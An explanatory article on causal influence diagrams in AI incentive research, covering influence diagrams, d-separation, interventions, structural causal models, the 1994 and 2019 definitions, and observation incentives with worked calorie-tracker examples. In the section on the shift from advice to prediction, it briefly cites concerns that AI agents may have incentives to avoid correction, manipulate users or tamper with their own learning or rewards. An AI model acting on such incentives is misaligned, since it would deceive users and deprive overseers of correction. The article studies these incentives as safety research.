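# Causal influence diagrams: how AI incentive research defines them

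## Background: influence diagrams and causal models

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node represents a fact about the environment, a choice an agent makes, or a quantity the agent tries to maximize. Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford and their colleagues have developed the definition since 2019 to study the incentives of AI systems. They use the graph alone to work out what a system has reason to observe, respond to or control.

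Causal influence diagrams combine two older tools, influence diagrams and causal models. Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, devised influence diagrams in the 1970s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the present form of causal models, which people use to predict the effects of acting on a system.

### Influence diagrams

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to be fit. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity. The system cannot measure activity, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker.

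An influence diagram of this problem has four nodes. Physical activity and step count are chance nodes, whose values the environment sets. Calorie intake is a decision node, whose value the system chooses. Fitness is a utility node, a number that the system tries to maximise. Arrows run from physical activity to step count and fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. The last arrow, from step count to calorie intake, is an information link, which means the system has the step count when it makes its recommendation. There is no information link from physical activity to calorie intake because the system doesn't observe physical activity.

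Suppose, using invented numbers, that activity is high or low with equal probability and that the tracker reports the true level with probability 0.8. The system recommends a large or a small intake. Fitness, the utility in this example, is 1 if the intake suits the activity (large with high, small with low) and 0 otherwise. The system's rule for choosing an intake is called a policy, and the policy's expected utility is the average utility over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under that policy. A policy that ignores the tracker has an expected utility of 0.5, whichever intake it recommends. Recommending a large intake after a high count and a small one after a low count raises the expected utility to 0.8, and no other policy does better. Solving an influence diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility.

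Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973, for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on the information the agency collected. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, there were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree, which has a separate branch for every sequence of events and choices. An influence diagram needs only one node for each variable. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the method in a 1981 technical report that was long hard to find. *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005) introduced its first publication in a journal.

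In Howard and Matheson's diagrams, the meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it enters. According to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy's *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, an arrow into a chance node indicates probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a utility node indicates that the utility is a function of the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node indicates what the decision maker knows when making the decision. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each chance node has a probability table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each utility node has a utility function. A decision node has a list of options but no probabilities.

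An ordinary influence diagram with several decisions also has a "no forgetting" condition. The decisions come in a fixed order, and at each one the decision maker remembers all earlier choices and everything known when making them. Bielza and colleagues illustrate this with an oil prospector who first decides whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. The diagram can omit the link from the first decision to the second because the condition implies it.

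### Bayesian networks and d-separation

An influence diagram with only chance nodes is a Bayesian network. More exactly, a Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph (one in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point) and a conditional probability distribution for each node given its parents. Together they determine the probability of every combination of values:

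P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. Adding a policy to the calorie diagram supplies the one distribution it lacks and makes it a Bayesian network too. With a, s, c and f for activity, step count, calorie intake and fitness, and π for the policy, the formula reads

P(a, s, c, f) = P(a) · P(s | a) · π(c | s) · P(f | a, c)

If all four variables have two values, a full table of their joint probabilities needs 15 independent numbers. The factorised form needs only nine because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption. A modeller who leaves out an arrow from activity to calorie intake, for instance, assumes that activity bears on the recommendation only through the step count. Including an arrow commits the modeller to much less, because the two variables may then depend on each other directly but need not.

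A modeller often wants to know which independences follow from the graph, whatever the probabilities. The d-separation test checks whether the variables already known block every path between two nodes, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Three patterns can occur at a node in the middle of a path, and Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an everyday example of each.

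In a chain, X → W → Y, knowing W blocks the path between X and Y. For example, if yesterday's stock price affects tomorrow's only through today's, then someone who knows today's price learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's.

In a fork, X ← W → Y, knowing W also blocks the path. For example, many coins favour one side when spun on a table. If W is a coin's bias and X and Y are the results of two spins, the first result helps predict the second only when the bias is unknown.

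In a collider, X → W ← Y, the path is instead closed until someone learns the value of W or one of its descendants, the nodes reachable from W by following arrows. Suppose a visitor to a friend's house may have a cold or a cat allergy, and neither is initially evidence about the other. Once the visitor sneezes, the two become rival explanations, so ruling out the allergy makes a cold more likely.

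Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give the full rule for d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

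In the calorie diagram, two paths connect step count and fitness. One is the chain through calorie intake, and the other is the fork at physical activity. Fixing calorie intake blocks only the chain. The fork stays open, which is why step count can help in choosing the intake.

### Causal Bayesian networks and interventions

Nothing so far requires the arrows to represent causes. Shachter illustrates this gap with a car's petrol tank and its gauge. A simplified version of the example needs only two binary variables and made-up numbers. Let X be the gauge reading and Y the state of the tank, each either full or empty. The joint probabilities are 0.45 that both are full, 0.45 that both are empty, and 0.05 for each kind of mismatch.

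The graph Y → X fits these figures if the tank is full with probability 0.5 and the gauge agrees with the tank with probability 0.9. The graph X → Y fits them equally well if the gauge reads full with probability 0.5 and the tank agrees with the gauge with probability 0.9. No number of observations could distinguish the two networks.

The two graphs give different results when someone pushes the gauge's needle to "full". Pearl writes this act as do(X = full) to distinguish it from seeing that X is full. In the graph Y → X, the act cuts the arrow into the gauge and doesn't affect the tank, which is still full with probability 0.5. The graph X → Y wrongly implies that pushing the needle makes the tank full with probability 0.9.

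A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that gives the right answer for every such act, on any set of its variables. When someone sets the variables Y to the values y, the distributions of those variables drop out of the product and all the others stay as they were:

P(v | do(Y = y)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables outside Y

This holds for every combination of values v that agrees with y, and any other combination has probability zero. This requirement is strong because each remaining distribution has to stay the same no matter what happens to the rest of the system.

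A hard intervention fixes variables at chosen values. A soft intervention replaces the rule that determines a variable's value, and the new rule may depend on the variable's old parents or on different ones. In the product, a new distribution replaces the variable's old one. Hammond and colleagues treat a hard intervention as a soft intervention whose new rule always gives the same value.

The fitness tracker can illustrate both kinds of intervention, if its arrows are causal and the system follows the tracker as before. Tampering with the device so that it always reports a high count is a hard intervention on step count. The system then always recommends a large intake, which suits the person only half the time, so expected utility falls to 0.5. By comparison, expected utility is 0.8 after observing a high count on a tracker that has not been tampered with. If the manufacturer instead fits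 a cheaper sensor that reports the true level with probability 0.7, that is a soft intervention. It leaves the arrow from physical activity in place, and expected utility becomes 0.7.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model goes one step further into the mechanism. It replaces each probability table by a deterministic function and moves all the chance into separate inputs. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

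- exogenous variables U, which factors outside the model determine;
- endogenous variables V, which the model explains;
- a structural function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), which computes its value from its parents and its exogenous inputs;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

For the tracker, let the exogenous variable be an error that occurs with probability 0.2. The structural function for step count returns the true activity level if there is no error and the opposite level if there is one. The probability table is the same as before, but the model now separates how the device works from whether an error occurs on a given day. Hammond and colleagues assume that every endogenous variable has exactly one exogenous input and that these inputs are independent. Bareinboim and colleagues also allow variables to share inputs, which can represent a hidden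 common cause.

The values u of the exogenous variables determine the values of all the other variables, so each u describes a single case. The potential response Yₓ(u) is the value Y would take in case u if the constant x replaced the function for X. The probability that Y = y under do(X = x) is the total probability of all cases u in which Yₓ(u) = y.

Potential responses also give meaning to questions about what would have happened. Suppose that one day the tracker reported a high count, the system recommended a large intake, and fitness was 0. Pearl's method determines whether a small intake would have been better in three steps. The first, abduction, uses the evidence to revise the probabilities of the exogenous variables. Because a large intake led to poor fitness, activity must have been low and the tracker must have erred. The second, action, replaces the system's rule with the constant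 "small". The third, prediction, computes fitness using the revised probabilities, and the result is 1 with certainty. Given the high count alone, the probability that a small intake would turn out well was 0.2.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association covers what we can infer about one variable from observing another, written P(y | x). Intervention covers what happens if someone acts, written P(y | do(x)). The counterfactual level covers what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a two-page note, matches each level to a model. A Bayesian network is enough to answer questions of association, a causal Bayesian network can also answer questions of intervention, and counterfactual questions in general require a structural causal model.

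Bareinboim and colleagues work through an imaginary drug for which the levels give very different figures. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Only resistant patients ever have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with this symptom. Among the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if health officials gave it to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved only about 2% of the patients who went without it and died. Nearly all of them lacked resistance, which shows that the doctors had been giving the drug to the right people.

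Experiments can settle the second of these questions but not, in general, the third. An example with two fair coins shows why. The first coin decides who gets a treatment. In one model, the second coin alone decides who recovers. In the other, it decides whether a patient recovers only if treated or only if untreated. In both models, half of the treated and half of the untreated recover, so a randomised trial could not distinguish the models. But if a treated patient did not recover, it is certain that without treatment the same patient would have stayed ill in the first model and recovered in the second. The two models share a causal Bayesian network and differ only in their structural functions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost every structural causal model, full knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered.

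### The arrows of an ordinary influence diagram

Hammond and colleagues place influence diagrams between the first level and the second. A decision works like an intervention, since the agent sets the variable from outside, but the arrows between the other nodes need only reflect probabilistic dependence. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, report that decision analysts had avoided notions of cause, largely because nobody had offered a precise definition.

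Even the arrows that leave a decision don't reliably show what it affects. Heckerman and Shachter imagine a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half for either call, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any particular toss, changing the call changes the outcome. In their opposite example, a person decides whether to smoke and what to eat, and a gene affects both lung cancer and cardiovascular health. A diagram that leaves out the gene can contain a path of arrows from smoking to cardiovascular health that cannot be removed without asserting a false independence, although of the two decisions, only diet affects cardiovascular health in this example.

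The calorie diagram has the same ambiguity between its chance nodes. An analyst could reverse the arrow between physical activity and step count and adjust the two probability tables to match. The reversed diagram would describe the decision problem equally well, with the same joint distribution under every policy, the same best policy and the same expected utility of 0.8. But the two diagrams give different results if their arrows are read as causes and someone tampers with the tracker so that it always reports a high count. Expected utility falls to 0.5 in the original diagram but stays at 0.8 in the reversed one, as if the false count had made the person more active. Howard and Matheson's rules allow both diagrams, so predicting the effect of tampering also requires knowing which arrows, if any, are causal.

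## What "causal" meant in influence diagrams before 2019, and why it was not enough

Heckerman and Shachter introduced the term "causal influence diagram" in 1994, in the paper with the coin bet and smoking decision examples. They worked in decision analysis and wanted a notion of cause that would help people make decisions. If a diagram meets their condition, a path of arrows leads from each decision to everything it can change. But the condition puts few constraints on the other arrows, which research on AI incentives also depends on.

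### Cause relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, explain their definition with a physician who recommends for or against a drug. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and recovers or doesn't. Some patients follow the advice, some do the opposite, and others take or refuse the drug whatever the physician says. The drug may help, hurt or make no difference. Each of the twelve possible kinds of patient is a "state of the world". The physician doesn't know which state is the true one, but the state and the recommendation together determine what happens.

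A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it has the same value whatever the decision maker chooses. The patient's genotype is unresponsive to the recommendation. Recovery is responsive, because a patient who follows advice and is helped by the drug will recover only if the physician recommends it. An unresponsive variable is always probabilistically independent of the decision, but a variable can also be independent of the decision and still respond to it, as in the bet on a fair coin.

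The recommendation affects recovery only through the drug. In every possible state, if the patient would take the drug under both recommendations or under neither, the outcome is also the same under both. Heckerman and Shachter call recovery unresponsive to the recommendation "in states limited by" taking the drug. In general, let X[S, d] be the value of X in state S under choice d. Then X is unresponsive to the decisions D in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and any two choices d₁ and d₂,

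Y[S, d₁] = Y[S, d₂] implies X[S, d₁] = X[S, d₂]

A set of variables C is a cause of x with respect to D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no proper subset of C meets this condition. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation on its own is also a cause of recovery, since more than one set can meet the definition.

A variable can therefore be a cause only if some decision can change it. Suppose a gene influences how patients react to advice and to the drug. The gene is not a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation, although most people would call it one. It can become a cause if the model also includes a decision that alters the gene, such as retroviral therapy. That decision can be imaginary, so nobody has to be able to carry it out.

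Heckerman and Shachter see this dependence on decisions as an advantage. They imagine someone who believes that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would affect the risk of breast cancer through the person's sex, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Whether sex causes breast cancer then has no answer until someone specifies the decision.

Heckerman and Shachter also object to Pearl's use of interventions as a starting point. Giving someone a large sum of money they know is stolen makes them wealthier, but it is an intervention on wealth alone only if the theft has no effect of its own on their happiness. Deciding whether an act is an intervention on a single variable therefore already requires causal knowledge. They avoid this circularity by defining both causes and interventions in terms of responsiveness.

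### The condition on the diagram

In the 1994 paper, an influence diagram is causal if every chance node is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by its parents. A modeller can check this one node at a time. The coin diagram that omits the coin fails the check because the win has no parents but changes with the bet. Adding an arrow from the bet to the win fixes the diagram.

Heckerman and Shachter prove that these local checks are enough to draw conclusions from missing paths. If no directed path leads from any decision to a variable, no decision affects it. If every such path runs through some set of nodes, the decisions affect the variable only by changing those nodes. But a path can exist without any effect. The smoking diagram that leaves out the gene meets the condition even though it contains a path from smoking to cardiovascular health.

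Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, made this theorem the definition. They call a diagram causal if a variable is unresponsive to the decisions whenever no directed path leads to it from a decision, and unresponsive in states limited by Y whenever every such path includes a node from Y. This definition is equivalent to the earlier one because every directed path into a node passes through one of its parents. Its scope is easier to see, since both conditions concern paths that start at a decision.

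Arrows elsewhere in the diagram can point either way. In the calorie example, the system's recommendation changes neither the person's physical activity nor the step count, so both variables are unresponsive and pass the check whatever parents they have. The diagram is therefore causal in the 1994 sense whether the arrow runs from activity to step count, as in the original, or from step count to activity. The reversed arrow wrongly implies that tampering with the tracker would make the person more active.

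The condition is also weak for many nodes that a decision does affect. In a diagram with one decision, any node with a direct arrow from that decision passes automatically, whatever its other parents are, because holding the node's parents fixed also fixes the decision. Only nodes without a direct arrow from the decision, such as the patient's recovery, can fail. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the condition the narrower name "causal decision-consequences property" and notes that its own, fully causal diagrams always have it.

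### Howard canonical form and Dawid's functional diagram

Howard wanted to value information that a person could gather before making a decision. People can't observe whether smoking will give them lung cancer before they choose whether to smoke, but a test might show how susceptible their lungs are. A diagram in Howard canonical form can represent such a test. A diagram is in this form if it meets the 1994 condition and every chance node downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. An extra parent, called the mechanism, represents the uncertainty and is not affected by the decision.

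In Heckerman and Shachter's smoking example, the mechanism has four states: the person gets cancer only if they smoke, only if they don't, in either case, or in neither. An ordinary diagram needs two probabilities, one for smokers and one for non-smokers, but a distribution over the four states needs three. The number of states grows quickly with the number of parents that the decision affects. If a yes-or-no variable has three such parents, each also yes-or-no, its mechanism can have 256 states.

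Canonical form also lets an analyst answer some counterfactual questions. For example, a non-smoker without cancer may ask how likely they would have been to get cancer if they had smoked. The analyst draws two copies of each variable that the decision affects, one for the actual choice and one for the hypothetical choice, and connects both copies to the same mechanism. The actual outcome is evidence about the mechanism, and the analyst uses that evidence to calculate the probability of cancer in the hypothetical case.

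Only variables that the decision affects get this kind of mechanism. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agent Incentives* that canonical form therefore supports counterfactual reasoning only downstream of decisions. They also wanted to know how an upstream change, in something the agent only observes or reacts to, would alter the agent's choice.

The closest forerunner of Everitt and colleagues' structural causal influence model is the "functional influence diagram", which the statistician Philip Dawid described in 2002. According to Everitt and colleagues, its chance and utility nodes have functions, and random inputs supply the uncertainty. A decision node has no function until the agent selects one. They formalised this idea and renamed it to match the more common term "structural causal model".

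Dawid has been sceptical of deterministic functions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* reports his view that a suitable probabilistic model can answer counterfactual questions more accurately. Dawid (2014) also considers his decision-theoretic approach to causality more straightforward than approaches that add potential responses or functional relationships. In the smoking example, the functions add a third number to the two in the ordinary diagram. Experiments could supply those two but, as with the two models built from coins, not the whole mechanism, so the third has to come from some further assumption.

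### Two pairs of diagrams

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues use two pairs of small diagrams to show that the older condition is too weak for analysing incentives. The diagrams in each pair both meet the condition and have the same joint distribution under every policy, but they differ in what happens when something other than the agent changes a variable.

In the first pair of diagrams, the agent sets D to 0 or 1, and X copies D. In one diagram, the utility is U = X + D, with arrows into U from both X and D. In the other, U = 2D, and there is no arrow from X to U. Since X always equals D, both formulas give U = 0 when D is 0 and U = 2 when D is 1. In each diagram, D has direct arrows to X and U, so both nodes pass the 1994 check automatically. Both diagrams are also in canonical form, because every node after the decision is deterministic.

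An intervention on X separates them:

| Agent's choice | Intervention | U = X + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| D = 1 | none | 2 | 2 |
| D = 0 | do(X = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| D = 1 | do(X = 0) | 1 | 2 |

If X does affect U, only the first diagram shows that the agent gains part of its utility by influencing X. To detect this, Everitt and colleagues compare the utility under an optimal policy with what it would be if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen differently. The best choice is D = 1, which gives a utility of 2. If X took the value it would have had under D = 0, utility would fall to 1 in the first diagram and stay at 2 in the second. They call the dependence in the first diagram an instrumental control incentive on X.

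They add that X has positive value of control in the first diagram, meaning that the agent could do better if it could also choose the rule for X. With these functions, that is true only if X can exceed 1, because D = 1 already sets X to 1. If X could be 2, for example, the agent could reach a utility of 3. The conclusion about the graphs still holds. Controlling X is valuable for some choice of functions when there is an arrow from X to U, but never without the arrow, because X then cannot affect U.

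The second pair of diagrams differs upstream of the decision. In both, the agent observes X before choosing D, and U = X + D. In one diagram, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X copies Y. In the other, X is random in the same way, and Y copies X. The decision affects neither X nor Y, so the older condition allows the arrow between them to point either way.

Now suppose the agent's policy is to copy X. In the first diagram, setting Y to 1 makes X 1, so the agent chooses 1 and U is 2. In the second diagram, setting Y to 1 doesn't affect X. X is still 1 only half the time, so the agent still chooses 1 only half the time and expected utility stays at 1.

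Copying X is a poor policy with this utility, though, because D = 1 is always the better choice. An optimal agent ignores X, so changing Y does not affect its decision in either diagram. If U is instead 1 when D matches X and 0 otherwise, every optimal policy copies X. In the first diagram, every optimal agent's decision then depends on Y, which Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive. The second diagram cannot produce one with any choice of functions, because it has no directed path from Y to the decision. Value of control appears even with the original utility. An agent that always chooses 1 expects a utility of 1.5, and setting Y to 1 raises this to 2 in the first diagram only.

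The same structure occurs in one of Everitt and colleagues' main examples, a model that predicts the grades of university applicants. A student's race influences which high school they attend, and the model uses the school to make its prediction. A fairness analysis must determine whether a student of a different race would have received a different prediction. The prediction affects neither race nor school, so the 1994 condition would also accept a diagram with the arrow reversed, from school to race. In that diagram race has no influence on the prediction, so the diagram would not reveal the fairness problem.

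### Where the older condition is enough

An analyst needs no causal condition to choose a policy. Heckerman and Shachter say that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. The calorie diagram, for example, has the same best policy when its arrow is reversed. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on which observations are useful to an agent hold even if the arrows are not read as causal.

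The 1994 condition also helps answer questions about what a decision can and cannot change, and it requires comparatively little knowledge. A physician can use it without knowing whether a patient's blood pressure influences their weight or the other way round, if the recommendation affects neither. Canonical form can also require fewer probabilities than Pearl's structural equations. For a version of the drug example that includes the gene, Heckerman and Shachter count 13 in canonical form and 31 in a structural model with independent random inputs. Canonical form needs fewer because it allows the mechanisms to depend on the gene directly.

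Full causality becomes necessary when the question is about changing variables that no decision in the diagram controls. The older framework can handle this case by adding the missing decisions. Heckerman and Shachter define a "set decision" for a variable, with one option for each value the variable can be set to and another for doing nothing. Its only arrow goes to that variable. If a diagram meets their condition, has no superfluous arrows and includes a set decision for every chance node that has children, then each node's parents are its causes. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) similarly adds an intervention link into every node.

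Adding set decisions shows which diagram in each pair is wrong. In the first pair, suppose U = X + D is true, and add a decision that can set X. With D held at 0, changing X from 0 to 1 changes U from 0 to 1. The diagram with U = 2D now fails the 1994 check, because U changes while its only parent, D, stays the same. In the second pair, suppose X truly copies Y, and add a decision that can set Y. The reversed diagram also fails, because X has no parents in it but changes with the new decision.

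In the calorie example, the added decision is whether to tamper with the tracker, and the reversed diagram fails for a different reason. It requires the step count alone to determine the probability of high activity. But after a high count, that probability is 0.8 if nobody has tampered and 0.5 if someone has set the count to high. Adding an arrow from tampering to activity would let the diagram represent both probabilities, but a set decision may point only to the variable it sets.

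Shachter and Heckerman add decisions to a diagram to calculate the value of control. In one example, a business sees a sales forecast before choosing how much stock to hold. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing, because the forecast then carries no information about real demand. Making the forecast more accurate by changing how it depends on demand can be worth a good deal. They give each of these acts its own decision node, set to "idle" in the original situation. By their standards, the 2021 objection applies to a diagram that leaves out the decisions the analyst is asking about.

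That defence is sound, but it is awkward to apply to an AI system. The added decisions do not belong to the system, so an analyst would have to hold them all at "do nothing" while working out the system's best policy, then change them one at a time to see the effects. If every arrow is read as causal, the analyst can ask the same questions without the extra nodes. Everitt and colleagues cite Jern and Kemp (2011) and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015), who had already used influence diagrams in this way, though less formally, to model human decision-making.

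Both routes to full causality require the modeller to know what would happen if someone set each variable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it less severe for AI systems, because many of the causal relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. The difficulty is greater for some physical systems, such as Heckerman and Shachter's example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable lid. Putting weights on the lid sets the pressure, which then determines the volume, while fixing the lid in place sets the volume, which then determines the pressure. Each decision has its own causal diagram, but a single acyclic graph cannot contain arrows in both directions between pressure and volume, and nobody can let the lid move freely and hold it still at the same time.

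## The 2019 definition: graph, model and policy

The fully causal definition that Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg published in 2019 has three layers. A graph records the structure of the decision problem, a model adds probabilities, and a policy specifies the agent's behaviour.

### The graph

A CID graph is a tuple (W, E, D, U):

- W is a set of nodes, each of them a random variable.
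- E is a set of arrows that, together with W, forms a directed acyclic graph.
- D is an ordered set of nodes from W, the decision nodes.
- U is a set of other nodes from W, the utility nodes.

All remaining nodes are chance nodes. In the calorie example, W contains physical activity, step count, calorie intake and fitness, and E contains the four arrows between them. D contains only calorie intake, and U contains only fitness.

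The ban on cycles limits what an agent can observe. The system cannot observe the resulting fitness before it recommends an intake, because an arrow from fitness to calorie intake would create a cycle. When there is only one decision, the ban also prevents the agent's policy from changing the probabilities of what it observes.

In the February 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues called this object an "influence graph" and added the causal reading in a separate definition. The revised version calls the object a "CID graph". Everitt and Hutter (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the causal reading applies to arrows into chance and utility nodes but not to information links. Influence can still travel along an information link, for example when tampering with the tracker changes the system's recommendation.

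### The model and the policy

A CID model adds a set of probabilities P to the graph. Each variable has a finite number of possible values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers. For every node X except the decisions, P gives a conditional distribution P(x | pa_X).

The agent supplies a policy π(d | pa_D), which gives the probability of each option d in each decision context pa_D. As in the calorie diagram, the policy completes the joint distribution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses the same three types of node and completes the distribution with a policy.

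The value of a policy is the expected sum of the utility nodes. For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues write it as

V^π = Σ P(pa_D) Σ π(d | pa_D) · E[ΣU | pa_D, d]

The first sum runs over the decision contexts and the second over the options. The last term is the expected total utility of choosing d in a given context. An optimal policy has the highest value.

The invented numbers from the calorie example show how the formula works. Activity is high with probability 0.5, the tracker is right with probability 0.8, and fitness is 1 if the intake suits the activity and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high activity after a high count is

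(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A large intake therefore has an expected fitness of 0.8 after a high count. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Step count | Probability of this count | Expected fitness, large intake | Expected fitness, small intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The formula again gives 0.5 for a policy that ignores the count, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 for one that follows it, and 0.2 for one that does the opposite of what the count suggests. A randomised policy that follows the count with probability q and otherwise does the opposite has a value of 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when q is 1. Randomising never helps with a single decision, because the value in each context is a weighted average of the values of the options.

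### From advice to prediction

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams from a person's own beliefs and preferences to help that person choose. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they "invert the perspective" and use the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do after training. The reason, according to Everitt, Carey and colleagues in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, was a concern that AI agents may have incentives to avoid correction, manipulate users or influence their own learning inappropriately, and that training can create such incentives in ways that are hard to notice.

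The parts of the formal definition hardly change, but they now represent different things. The utility nodes represent the objective that developers train the system on, and the information links represent its inputs. The optimal policy is a forecast of the system's behaviour. Developers usually know the objective and the inputs, even when they cannot predict what the trained system will do.

The new purpose also explains why an ordinary causal graph is not enough. Everitt and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that admit students based on the department they apply to. Both want good students, but one also wants the right number in each department, while the other covertly wants a gender imbalance. In both cases, gender influences the choice of department, which influences admission, so the causal path from gender to the decision is the same. The graphs differ only in their utility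 nodes, which is why the second university has a reason to infer an applicant's gender from the department and the first does not.

Treating a trained system as an agent that maximises utility is partly a convenience. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After training, developers may freeze a system's parameters and stop sending it rewards, but it still acts as if it were optimising the reward from its training. For their purposes, a utility node is justified if it helps to predict behaviour, whether or not the system stores a corresponding number.

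### The value of an added information link

A decision node has no probabilities in the model because the analyst wants to work out the agent's choice. Leaving them out also makes it easy to change what the agent observes.

If the system could observe physical activity directly, the analyst would add an arrow from physical activity to calorie intake, raising the number of decision contexts from two to four. The probabilities of activity, step count and fitness would stay the same. If calorie intake were a chance node with a fixed probability table, the analyst would also have to fill in rows for the new contexts, and so decide in advance how the system would use the new information. A decision node avoids this, an advantage Everitt and colleagues later noted for their structural version of the diagram too.

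The value of observing a variable X is therefore a difference between two optimal values:

value of observing X = (highest V^π with the link X → D) − (highest V^π without it)

In the 2019 paper, an agent has an "observation incentive" for X if this difference is positive. X cannot be a descendant of the decision, but it can be a variable that the agent already observes. In that case, the analyst removes the link from X to the decision to make the comparison.

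Everitt and colleagues extend the calorie example with two more variables. One is an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates by multiplying the step count by 0.8 metres. The other is whether the person's gym clothes are dirty, which depends on physical activity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clothes are dirty with probability 0.9 after high activity and 0.1 after low activity. The best achievable values are:

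| What the system observes | Highest expected fitness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Step count | 0.8 |
| Step count and walking distance | 0.8 |
| Step count and gym clothes | 0.9 |
| Step count and physical activity | 1 |

The value of an observation depends on what else the agent can see. The step count is worth 0.3 to an agent that observes nothing else. Adding physical activity is worth another 0.2, and adding the walking distance is worth nothing because it only repeats the step count. The gym clothes are worth 0.1. They are a better guide than the step count, so the optimal policy follows them whenever the two disagree. The step count then no longer matters, and the agent would do just as well without its link.

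The comparison is between two systems, each with the best policy for its own inputs. It does not measure what happens when an already trained system loses an input, because its old policy may not be good without that input.

An analyst can often tell without any numbers whether there is an observation incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits one for X exactly when X is d-connected to at least one utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The graph permits no such incentive for walking distance, because the step count blocks its only path to fitness. It does permit one for gym clothes, because their path to fitness runs through physical activity, which the system does not observe.

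"Permits" means only that some choice of probabilities creates the incentive. If the gym clothes matched the activity with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the tracker would be more accurate, and the optimal policy would rely on it even when the clothes suggested the other activity. The clothes would then have no value, although the graph would be the same. Everitt and colleagues list this tendency to overestimate incentives among the limitations of their method, but they expect such cases to be rare. The statistician Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that variables that are not d-separated are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and Everitt and colleagues think a similar result probably holds for incentives. However, the clothes have no value at any accuracy between 0.5 and 0.8, not just at isolated values, because a little extra evidence often isn't enough to change a choice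 between two options.

### Agents that have to learn

To work out an optimal policy, an agent seems to need to know every probability in the model already, but most machine learning systems start out knowing little about their environment. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues address this problem using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the action and the environment's current state determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives rewards that depend on the states.

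The causal influence diagram has a separate node for each state, decision and reward at each time step. To represent unknown transition probabilities, the analyst adds a chance node Θ with an arrow to each state that depends on them. The model specifies a prior probability for each value of Θ and how the environment behaves under that value. Θ has no information link to any decision, so the agent has to infer its value from experience.

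For example, an agent might press one of two buttons, see the result, and press a button again. One button always leads to a good state, worth a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, worth 0. Θ determines which button is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The first press is a guess with an expected reward of 0.5. If the second decision has information links from the first action and its result, the agent can repeat a success or switch after a failure, so the second press always earns 1 and the highest expected total is 1.5. Without those links, the second press is another guess, and the expected total is 1. An agent that observed Θ before the first press would earn 2.

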